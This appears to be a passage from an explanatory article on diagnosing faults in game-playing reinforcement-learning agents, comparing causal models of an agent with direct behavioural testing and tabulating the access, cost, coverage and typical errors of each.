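The recovered model could still help explain why an agent refuses to buy keys. Tests of choices alone could not show whether the agent gives no weight to later rewards or never learned that keys open chests. If the agent accepts goals as inputs, a tester could give it the goal of opening a chest. If it then buys a key and opens the chest, it evidently knows how keys work. But most game-playing agents have one fixed objective, and a tester can't give them a new goal without retraining.

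### Choosing an approach

When trials are easy to run, it makes sense to start by running the agent, because a few hours of play can expose common faults and suggest their causes. A causal description is more useful when trials are dangerous or expensive, when the fault is rare, or when the repair depends on the reason for the fault. The two methods also work well in sequence. In CoinRun, the agent's unexpected run to the wall led to a question about causes and then to a better test.

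| | Causal description | Direct behavioural testing |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The agent's equations, or recordings detailed enough to fit them; the network's internal state to check how it computes its choices | A running copy of the agent and the game; control over the levels for anything beyond ordinary play |
| Cost | Mostly expert time if the equations are known; up to millions of levels if a program has to learn them | About 3 divided by the fault's frequency, in random levels; one or a few levels if the tester knows what to change; training a second program for some adversarial tests |
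| Coverage | Every situation and allowed intervention in the model, provided the equations are right | The situations tried, plus a statistical estimate for other levels from the same generator |
| What it means to find no fault | The equations imply none, but the agent may differ from them or the model may leave out the variable that matters | The fault is absent, rarer than about 3 divided by the number of levels, or dependent on conditions that nobody created |
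| Typical error | Trusting a neat model that doesn't match the agent | Settling on one reason for a result that several reasons could explain |
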